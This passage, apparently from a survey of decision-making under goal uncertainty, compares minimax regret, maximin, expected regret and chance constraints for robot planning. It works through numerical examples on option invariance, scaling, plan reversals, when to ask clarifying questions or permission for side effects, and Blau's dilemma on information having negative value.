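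Defenders of minimax regret reply that regret is meant to depend on what the agent could have done instead. Once c is available, an agent that picks a gives up 0.6 if goal 2 is true, up from 0.3. Manski adds that Chernoff relied on intuition and did not argue that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. Manski sees no need for a decision-maker's choice from the actual set of options to be consistent with its choices from hypothetical sets.

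That is a reasonable reply for a single decision, but an engineer has more reason to worry. If she tests how a robot chooses between a and b and then gives it a new tool, she has to repeat the test even if the robot never uses the tool. Someone could also steer the robot by offering it options they know it will reject.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats failures of Chernoff's principle as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, uncertainty that the agent does not reduce to a single set of probabilities. Stoye's axioms, as Halpern and Leung restate them, include a weaker principle that regret rules satisfy: adding options that are never strictly the best in any state does not change the ranking of the others.

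For candidate goals, this means that an unused policy can affect the choice only if it beats every existing policy under at least one goal. No policy can do that if the agent can already achieve each goal for certain. This condition holds in both grid examples, so Chernoff's objection to minimax regret does not apply there.

Maximin satisfies Chernoff's principle but fails a test that TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call bonus invariance. Under this test, adding the same amount to every option's value in one state should not change the choice, because the agent gets the bonus or penalty whatever it does. Suppose a fault lowers every policy's success rate under goal 1 by 0.5. Policy a now scores 0.5 and 0.4, and b scores 0.1 and 0.7. Maximin switches from b to a, although the fault affects both equally. Minimax regret still picks a, because the regrets haven't changed.

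Comparisons of this kind go back to John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), which studied several criteria through their axioms. Researchers usually cite the version he published in 1954. Nordbrock's *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (1974) lists eight desirable properties and reports that none of the commonly used criteria has them all. A variant called iterated minimax regret has all eight, but only under certain conditions.

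Averaging over a belief passes both the added-option test and the bonus test. An agent without a belief could average over the listed goals with equal weights, but its choice would then depend on how many times each goal is listed.

### Writing one goal as two

Suppose a strict goal has probability 0.4 and a loose one has 0.6, and every execution that satisfies the strict goal also satisfies the loose one. The designer then splits the loose goal into two formulas, each with probability 0.3 and each satisfied by exactly the same executions as the loose goal. The split doesn't change what the agent should do or how likely each goal is, but it changes the answers that two of the rules give.

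| Rule | One loose formula | Two loose formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Satisfy the loose goal | Satisfy the strict goal |
| Cut-off on the belief, δ = 0.4 | Keep only the loose goal (0.6) | Keep the strict goal and one loose formula (0.7) |
| True chance constraint, δ = 0.4 | Satisfying the loose goal is enough | No change |
| Expected regret | Satisfy the strict goal | No change |
| Minimax regret | Satisfy the strict goal | No change |

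Under expected regret, the two loose formulas contribute 0.3 each, the same total as the single formula's 0.6. The split doesn't affect minimax regret either, because listing the same regret twice doesn't change the largest one.

The split happens to make the agent safer here, because an execution that satisfies the strict goal satisfies every other candidate goal too. When the goals conflict, a split can make the agent much less likely to succeed. If the designer wrote the W2 goal in the conflicting example as six equally likely formulas, each would have a probability of about 0.13, just below the W0 goal's 0.15. Under the most-likely criterion, the agent would then go to W0, and its chance of success would fall from 0.8 to at most 0.2.

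Maximum coverage is sensitive in the opposite direction. In the same example, it would switch from satisfying W0 and W1 to satisfying W2 if the W2 formula appeared three times.

Philosophers have raised the same objection to My Favourite Theory. If someone's favourite moral theory is utilitarianism, it may lose first place once she distinguishes several versions of it. Gustafsson and Torpman (*In Defence of My Favourite Theory*, 2014) reply that two theories count as versions of one theory only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they give different prescriptions.

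The same reply works for exact duplicates among specifications. A program can check whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, and merging them before ranking would restore the loose goal's probability of 0.6. Merging doesn't help with near-duplicates, because two formulas that differ on one very unusual execution still count as separate goals, and each gets only its own share of the probability. The dinner-table belief probably had this problem to some extent, because its formulas shared many clauses but were ranked separately.

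Splitting a formula into two copies leaves expected regret unchanged only if the designer also divides its probability between them. Suppose a program initially gives every formula on its list the same probability. With two goals, each gets one half. If one goal is listed twice, it gets two thirds and the other one third, which can change which policy has the lowest expected regret. The minimax regret policy would stay the same.

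### Changing the scale of one goal

If we leave out c again and treat the success rates of policies a and b as rewards, multiplying both goals' rewards by ten doesn't change the choice, but multiplying only goal 2's rewards by ten can reverse it. In the second case, policy a is worth 1.0 under goal 1 and 4 under goal 2, and policy b is worth 0.6 and 7.

| Rule | Choice on the original scale | Choice after multiplying goal 2 by ten |
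|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, at even odds | a (average value 0.70 against 0.65) | b (3.8 against 2.5) |
| Minimax regret | a (largest regret 0.3 against 0.4) | b (0.4 against 3.0) |
| Maximin | b (lowest value 0.6 against 0.4) | a (1.0 against 0.6) |
| Most likely, if goal 1 is more probable | a | a |
| Most likely, if goal 2 is more probable | b | b |

Changing the scale of rewards under one goal doesn't affect the most-likely criterion, because that criterion never compares rewards under different goals. It also doesn't affect a true chance constraint if the designer decides separately for each goal what counts as success.

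The two regret rules compare differences in value, so they need a common unit for all the goals but not a common zero point. Maximin needs both, as the bonus test showed.

After the change of scale, every reward under goal 1 is lower than every reward under goal 2, so maximin depends only on goal 1. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms single out maximin when the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, a rule that excludes those states can also satisfy the axioms. Milnor's axioms therefore don't justify choosing by goal 1 alone here, particularly since the gap comes only from the choice of units.

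Scoring goals only as satisfied or not hides the problem, because every goal then has the same two possible scores. The earlier example weighted a violated ban on W2 more heavily than a missed delivery, which is this kind of change of scale.

The problem is clearer when goals have degrees of success. If one goal is scored by clearance from obstacles in metres and another by spare time in seconds, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the first goal's scores by 100.

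A common remedy is to normalise each goal by its best and worst achievable values:

normalised value = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

Normalising makes the result independent of the unit, but it assumes that the gap between worst and best matters equally under every goal. Suppose an agent can pursue only one of two goals, which are equally likely to be the true one. If it pursues the easy goal, it always succeeds; if it pursues the hard one, it succeeds at most 5% of the time. Pursuing the easy goal therefore gives a 50% chance of achieving the true goal, while pursuing the hard one gives at most a 2.5% chance. After normalising, the agent is indifferent between them, because a 5% chance of achieving the hard goal now counts as much as certain success on the easy one.

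Normalising can also make the choice under expected regret depend on options the agent doesn't pick. With only a and b available, a's normalised values are 1 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, and b's are 0 and 1. If goal 1 has a probability of 0.52, the agent picks a. Adding c lowers the worst value under goal 1 and raises the best value under goal 2, so b's normalised values become 0.6 and 0.5. The agent then switches to b, whose probability-weighted average is now about 0.55, compared with 0.52 for a and 0.48 for c.

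### Abandoning a plan halfway

Manski's reply to Chernoff is less convincing when the agent's own actions remove some of its options. Suppose the agent starts in front of two doors:

- **Left door:** the agent follows policy c.
- **Right door:** the agent then chooses between policies a and b.

At the start, all three policies are available, and the agent minimizes its maximum regret by planning to go through the right door and then follow b. Once it is through that door, c is no longer possible. If it then recalculates regret over only a and b, the maximum is 0.3 for a and 0.4 for b, so it switches to a. It does this without learning anything new about the goals, even though a's maximum regret was 0.6 when all three policies were available.

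*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) uses this effect to explain procrastination. In its example, a student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. The values below are illustrative and fit the example's conditions.

| Plan | Value if the exam is hard | Value if it is easy | Largest regret on day one | Largest regret on day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
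| Study both days | 6 | 0 | 5 | No longer possible |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day, the student plans to play and then study. On the second day, she compares only the two remaining plans and plays again.

One remedy is to keep calculating regret against all the original options, including those no longer possible. The student's maximum regret on day two is then 3 if she studies and 4 if she plays, so she studies. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that does this never abandons its plan if it learns nothing new along the way. This adds little work for a planner with a list of goals, which needs to store only the best achievable value for each goal, calculated at the start.

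Consequentialists object that a rational agent should ignore options it can no longer take. Halpern and Leung show that an agent that ignores them can't always keep to its plan. In the example with the doors, the agent behind the right door faces the same choice between a and b whether or not c was ever available. It planned to choose b if c was available and a if it wasn't. An agent that ignores c must make the same choice in both cases, so it will abandon its plan in one of them.

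Keeping the lost options in the comparison is not always enough if the agent learns something new. In another version of the exam example, the student weighs two beliefs using the weighted rule from the previous section. The first belief, with weight 1, is that the exam will certainly be hard and short. The second, with weight 0.6, gives a probability of one third to each of three outcomes: hard and long, easy and short, and easy and long.

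Studying on day two has a regret of 1 if the exam is hard and short, 5 if it is easy and short, and 0 if it is long. Playing has a regret of 3 if the exam is long and 0 if it is short. On day one, the largest weighted regret is 1 for studying and 1.2 for playing, so she plans to study. That evening she finds out whether the exam is hard or easy:

- If it is hard, the second belief's weight falls to 0.2, because that belief gave the news a probability of only one third. Playing now has a weighted regret of 0.6, compared with 1 for studying.
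- If it is easy, only the second belief remains possible. Playing has a regret of 1.5, compared with 2.5 for studying.

She therefore plays whatever the news, although she had planned to study. Halpern and Leung give a condition on the set of beliefs that prevents such reversals if the agent also keeps the lost options in the comparison. Roughly, the set must allow the agent to combine one belief about what it will learn with other beliefs about what follows from each piece of news. The condition is related to one called rectangularity, which they note often fails in practice. An agent that has a single belief, updates it correctly and minimises expected regret has no reason to abandon its plan.

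Another remedy is sophistication, in which the agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. Halpern and Leung give the example of a diner who is allergic to either MSG or basil. Her plan under minimax regret is to go to a Chinese restaurant and order plain rice, but once there she would order the stir-fry, which contains MSG. If she foresees this, she goes to an Italian restaurant instead.

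Sophistication doesn't help the agent. It knows that, once through the right door, it would choose *a*, so it can only choose between *a* and *c*. It still goes right and follows *a*, which has a maximum regret of 0.6, although *b* has a maximum regret of only 0.4.

The simplest way to avoid these reversals is for the robot to compute a policy once and follow it to the end. Regan and Boutilier's method produces a policy for the whole run, so the reversals arise only if the robot replans partway through.

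Replanning can also lead to violations of a chance constraint. Suppose a designer allows a 10% overall chance of failure on a two-stage task. If the robot takes a 10% risk in the first stage and then replans with a fresh tolerance of 10%, its overall chance of failure is 19%. To prevent this, the planner has to deduct the risk already taken from the tolerance for the rest of the run.

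## What each criterion says about asking for more information

An agent can often ask someone about the goal before it acts, or show them an attempt and have them judge it. The value of an answer is how much it improves the agent's prospects, which each criterion measures differently.

### What one answer is worth

In the conflicting example, the agent's true goal is to visit W2 (probability 0.80), to visit W0 but never W2 (0.15), or to visit W1 but never W2 (0.05). Suppose someone offers to tell the agent its true goal before it sets off.

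| Criterion | Without the answer | With the answer | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | Succeeds with probability 0.8 | Succeeds with probability 1 | 0.2 |
| Minimax regret | Maximum regret of 0.5 | Maximum regret of 0 | 0.5 |
| Most likely | Plans as if success were certain | Succeeds with probability 1 | 0 |
| True chance constraint, δ = 0.2 | Meets the constraint | Meets the constraint | 0 |
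| True chance constraint, δ = 0.1 | No policy meets the constraint | Meets the constraint | Makes the task possible |

The 0.2 in the first row is what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. It is also the lowest expected regret the agent can achieve without asking. The two are always equal because an agent that knows the goal has no regret. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to model when people ask questions.

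If the W2 goal had a probability of 0.999, the answer would still be worth 0.5 under minimax regret, but only 0.001 to an agent that minimised expected regret.

The most-likely criterion gives the agent no reason to ask, because it treats the W2 goal as certain. This is a serious flaw. In the earlier variant with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the answer would raise the agent's real chance of success from 0.4 to 1. An agent that minimised expected regret would gain less, because its chance of success without asking is already 0.6, but it would still have a reason to ask.

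A question can also reduce uncertainty without being useful. A run through W0 and W1 satisfies both goals that forbid W2, so asking "Is W2 forbidden?" is worth the full 0.2. Asking which of those two goals is more likely is worth nothing, because the agent would act the same either way.

Suppose the user's answer to "Is W2 forbidden?" is right with probability r, whichever goal is true. An agent that follows the answer succeeds with probability r, and one that ignores it and visits W2 succeeds with probability 0.8. Under expected regret, the answer helps only if r is above 0.8. Under minimax regret, it helps if r is above 0.5, because following it then lowers the maximum regret from 0.5 to 1 − r.

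The minimax-regret agent gets this benefit only if it plans its response before it hears the answer. If it recalculates afterwards from the list of goals alone, every goal is still possible, so it tosses the coin again.

### Weighing a question against its cost

Questions take time and annoy people, so an agent needs a rule for when to stop. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent works out how much each possible question would raise its expected utility, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

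*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that acting can also provide information. If the agent does the wrong thing, the user may correct it, and the agent can try again. When a mistake is easy to undo, such as fetching the wrong cup, this favours acting over asking about every detail.

Both methods look only one step ahead, which can make an agent stop asking questions too early. Suppose r is 0.75 in the example above. One answer has no value under expected regret, because the agent would visit W2 whatever the user said. But if two users answer independently and both say that W2 is forbidden, the probability that they are right is about 0.69, and the agent should change its plan. Getting two answers raises its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.8625. An agent that looked one question ahead would never ask, even if the penalty for each question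 were only 0.01.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether people weigh questions this way. In their first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list every drink, guess which kind the customer wants and list only that kind, or ask. In the model, a short list of the right kind is worth 1, a short list of the wrong kind 0, and the full list 1 − c, where c is the penalty for listing everything. If the best guess is wrong with probability e, the expected regret is the smaller of e and c. The bartender should therefore ask only when guessing is risky and the full list is long.

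The results fit this prediction. With eight options, participants asked more often when they didn't know the customer's preference than when they were almost sure of it. With four options, there was no clear difference, and those who were unsure tended to list everything. The overlapping example is like the four-option case. Visiting W0, W1 and W2 covers every goal without reducing success, so an agent minimizing expected regret has no reason to ask.

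The second experiment fits less well. Participants rated how likely they were to ask or act after instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Their ratings for asking were about 20 points out of 100 higher with two cabinets than with one. They did not rise further with three, although a random guess would then be wrong more often. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the ratings rose by only about 4 points. People seem to have reacted more to being in doubt than to how serious a mistake would be, though their ratings for acting without asking kept falling as the doubt increased.

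### Asking only about rewards that matter

An agent that knows only a range for each reward could ask about any of them. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which ask whether the reward for taking a given action in a given state is at least b. They set b at the middle of the current range, so either answer halves the range. A user who finds b hard to judge can instead compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble.

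They compare two ways of choosing the next question:

- **Halve the largest gap:** ask about the reward with the widest range.
- **Current solution:** multiply the width of each range by how often the agent's policy, or the witness policy, takes that action in that state. Ask about the reward with the largest product.

For example, suppose one reward has a range of width 10, but both policies take its action only 0.1 times per run on average. Another reward has a range of width 3, and one of the policies takes its action twice. Halving the largest gap means asking about the first reward, because its range is wider. The current-solution rule selects the second, because its product is 3 × 2 = 6, compared with 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the first.

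Regan and Boutilier tried both rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and so 50 unknown rewards. With minimax regret and the current-solution rule, the agent reached a maximum regret of zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proved that its policy was optimal. The reward ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. Halving the largest gap reduced the total width to 15.6% of the original but reduced regret more slowly. Most of the questions under that rule must therefore have been about rewards that made little difference to the best policy.

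The current-solution agent asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones. It found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but needed more to prove that the policy was good. Maximum regret also provides a stopping rule, since the user can stop answering once this bound on the policy's loss is small enough.

The server-allocation task had 900 combinations of state and action. After 200 questions, the minimax-regret agent's regret was almost zero, and it had asked about only 12% of the combinations. A maximin agent that also used the current-solution rule asked about 68%. In the random MDPs, the minimax-regret agent even got better worst-case values than the maximin agents, except in the early stages, because its questions were more informative.

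These experiments are good evidence that minimax regret is better than maximin for choosing which questions to ask, but not that it is better than expected regret, which Regan and Boutilier did not test. The simulated users also never gave a wrong answer, and a single wrong answer to a bound query can permanently exclude the true reward from the range.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, a 2026 paper on learning people's priorities for allocating donor hearts, raises two further problems. Minimax regret bounds the loss after the questions, but it doesn't limit in advance how many questions the agent will need to reach a given bound. A low regret also applies only to the policies that were available when the agent asked. If a robot learns just enough about the rewards to cross one building, it may have to ask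 again in the next, because 67.8% of the uncertainty remains.

An agent that expects to face many tasks can aim to learn the user's priorities themselves. Suppose it represents them as a list of weights, u, scaled to length 1, and its estimate is û. If any such list could also be an outcome, the best outcome for u would be u itself, and the regret from choosing û would be:

1 − u · û = ½ × (distance between u and û)²

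Reducing the maximum regret to ε²/2 would then guarantee that the estimate is within ε of the true weights, whatever policies become available later.

### Asking permission for side effects

Sometimes the agent knows its task but not what it is allowed to disturb. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening doors. The robot must not change anything without permission, but the user doesn't want to answer a question about every object in the building.

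The method first drops irrelevant objects. An object is relevant only if the robot's best route would change it under some combination of permissions. In the example, the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, but a third box and another door are not, because no best route changes them.

The robot can then ask one question about at most k objects. Its regret for a question is how much better it could have done by asking a different question of the same size, and it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret.

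Suppose the robot can ask about only one feature (k = 1), and a route that needs no permission takes 10 minutes. Crossing the carpet would take 4 minutes, and going through a closed door would take 7. If the robot asks about the carpet, it loses at most 3 minutes, which happens when the carpet is forbidden but the door was allowed. If it asks about the door, it could lose 6 minutes, which happens when the door is forbidden but the carpet was allowed. An agent that minimises maximum regret would therefore ask about the carpet. But if the carpet has a 20% chance of being allowed and the door 90%, asking about the carpet saves 1.2 minutes on average and asking about the door saves 2.7, so an agent that minimises expected regret would ask about the door.

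Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and took less time than that search as k grew. A simpler method that builds the question greedily did well for small k but fell behind for larger k. The algorithm's advantage was largest when all 10 carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only four. In a short test that assigned probabilities to the user's answers, the algorithm also had lower expected regret than the greedy method, unless permission was very likely or very unlikely.

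A poorly chosen question slows the robot but never makes it less safe, because the robot still changes only what it has permission to change. This works only if the robot already has a safe route. For a robot without one, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

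### Showing an attempt and asking for a verdict

Most people can tell whether a robot set the table properly, even though few can tell whether an LTL formula expresses what they mean. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the robot therefore performs the task in a way that might be wrong and asks the teacher whether it was acceptable.

The robot chooses the attempt whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5, a strategy called uncertainty sampling. In the compiled MDP for expected regret, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a reward of 0, so the planner looks for the final record whose reward is closest to 0. It then changes the rewards so that only runs ending in that record earn +1, and computes a new policy.

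Suppose the loose specification (probability 0.7) is to place the bowl and never the fork, and the strict one (probability 0.3) also requires placing the plate before the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both, and placing the fork violates both, so neither attempt would teach the robot anything. Placing only the bowl satisfies only the loose specification, so it is acceptable with probability 0.7. The teacher's response would then make one specification very improbable, the strict one if the teacher accepts the attempt or the loose one if the teacher rejects it.

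This question has no value under expected regret, because the robot could satisfy both specifications without asking. Asking may give the robot more flexibility, since it can skip the plate if the loose specification is true. A designer who wants the robot to ask such questions has to value that flexibility, or accurate beliefs for later tasks, in addition to success.

The experiment compared the method with two alternatives in simulated tasks of visiting some places and avoiding others. All three started with the same two demonstrations, then added one to six runs, which were either attempts chosen by uncertainty sampling, random attempts, or more demonstrations from the teacher. The experiment used 200 simulated tasks for each number of added runs.

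Uncertainty sampling produced the beliefs closest to the true specification, and its lead grew with the number of runs. Extra demonstrations made the robot about as confident but less accurate, probably because several demonstrations happened to be identical, which made the robot confident in rules that the task didn't have. An attempt that breaks a supposed rule can correct this mistake. It is also the best remedy when teachers always put the plates down first.

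In the user study described earlier, the final beliefs had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true specification, measured by shared clauses. The most likely formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught the robot to place all five objects in a partly fixed order, but for only two of the six who taught a task with two optional objects and one forbidden one. The study shows that uncertainty sampling works with real teachers, but every participant used it, so the study could not compare it with further demonstrations.

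The robot also risks doing something wrong when it asks by acting. That is harmless when it puts down a bowl, but not when it drives to W2 to find out whether someone is working there. In such cases it should ask in words first, as Zhang and colleagues' robot does.

### Blau's dilemma

Free information normally can't make an agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it. The textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A perfect forecast raises the expected value of the decision from 77 to 91, so it is worth 14.

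Under chance constraints, information can have a negative value. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which partial information has a negative value and perfect information has an even lower one.

In a small example of this, goal G1 has probability 0.9 and costs 1 to satisfy, while G2 has probability 0.1 and costs 5. The agent wants to minimise cost, the tolerance is 0.1, and the agent doesn't randomise.

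| Situation | If G1 is true | If G2 is true | Average cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Satisfies G1 for 1 | Satisfies G1 for 1 and fails | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Answer, with the constraint applied afterwards | Satisfies G1 for 1 | Satisfies G2 for 5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Answer, with the constraint applied once beforehand | Satisfies G1 for 1 | Does nothing and fails | 0.9 | 0.9 |

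Without an answer, the agent satisfies G1 and accepts a 10% chance of failure. If it learns that G2 is true, it knows that satisfying G1 will fail, so a constraint that applies after every answer forces it to spend 5. Its average cost rises to 1.4, so the free answer has a value of −0.4. If the user answered only half the time, the average cost would be 1.2 and the value −0.2. This matches Blau's ordering, in which perfect information is worse than partial information and both are worse than none.

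The anomaly disappears if the constraint applies once, to the whole plan, before the answer arrives. The agent could then ignore the answer and pay 1, so the information can't make it worse off. It can do better by spending nothing when G2 is true, which lowers the average cost to 0.9. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that apply maximin to a set of beliefs. Free information can harm such an agent if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it may choose a plan that ignores the information.

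The lowest-cost plan is still hard to accept, because the agent does nothing even though it knows that the user wants G2. The tolerance allows it to fail 10% of the time. Most users would object, which suggests that they care about success in a way that a cost and a tolerance don't capture.

Suppose instead that each success is worth 10, and the agent maximises this value minus its costs. It behaves as in the first two rows of the table, satisfying G1 without an answer and the true goal with one. But the answer raises its average net value from 8 to 8.6, so the answer is worth 0.6 rather than −0.4. The chance-constrained agent also incurs the cost of the extra successes, but its criterion gives them no value because they exceed the required 90%.

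### The replies to Blau

In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) separated the claim that perfect information was worth less than sample information from the claim that both had negative values. They also objected that Blau had only hinted at how the example supported his wider criticisms about the differences between Bayesian and classical statistics.

*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) criticised the method more broadly. It compared the method with models that include the cost of dealing with failures afterwards, found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

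The dispute resumed with Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), which studied decisions made after seeing a sample. The paper used a utility function under which information did not have negative value. LaValle (1987) replied that using this function replaced the chance-constrained problem with a different one, so the result did not refute Blau's example. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) gave a counterexample to part of LaValle's argument.

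Nau reviewed the exchange the same year in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. The small case above supports LaValle's point. An agent that values each success at 10 makes the same choices as the constrained agent but values the answer differently, so the two problems aren't equivalent.

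The same problem affects engineers who must keep a structure's estimated probability of failure below a legal limit. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) shows that information can have negative value for a decision-maker whose priorities differ from those behind the regulation. A bridge owner, for example, may prefer not to install a free sensor if a bad reading would force a repair the owner considers unnecessary.

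Such constraints can also make almost irrelevant information very valuable. Suppose G1 has a probability of 0.89 and G2 has 0.11, with the same costs and tolerance as before. Satisfying G1 alone just misses the required 90%, so the agent has to satisfy both goals at a cost of 6. A free hint then moves the probability of G1 to either 0.90 or 0.88, with equal chances. Half the time the agent can now satisfy G1 alone at a cost of 1, so its average cost falls from 6 to 3.5, although the hint changes the probability of each goal by only 0.01. Without such a constraint, information that hardly changes an agent's belief is worth almost nothing, as Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020) note.
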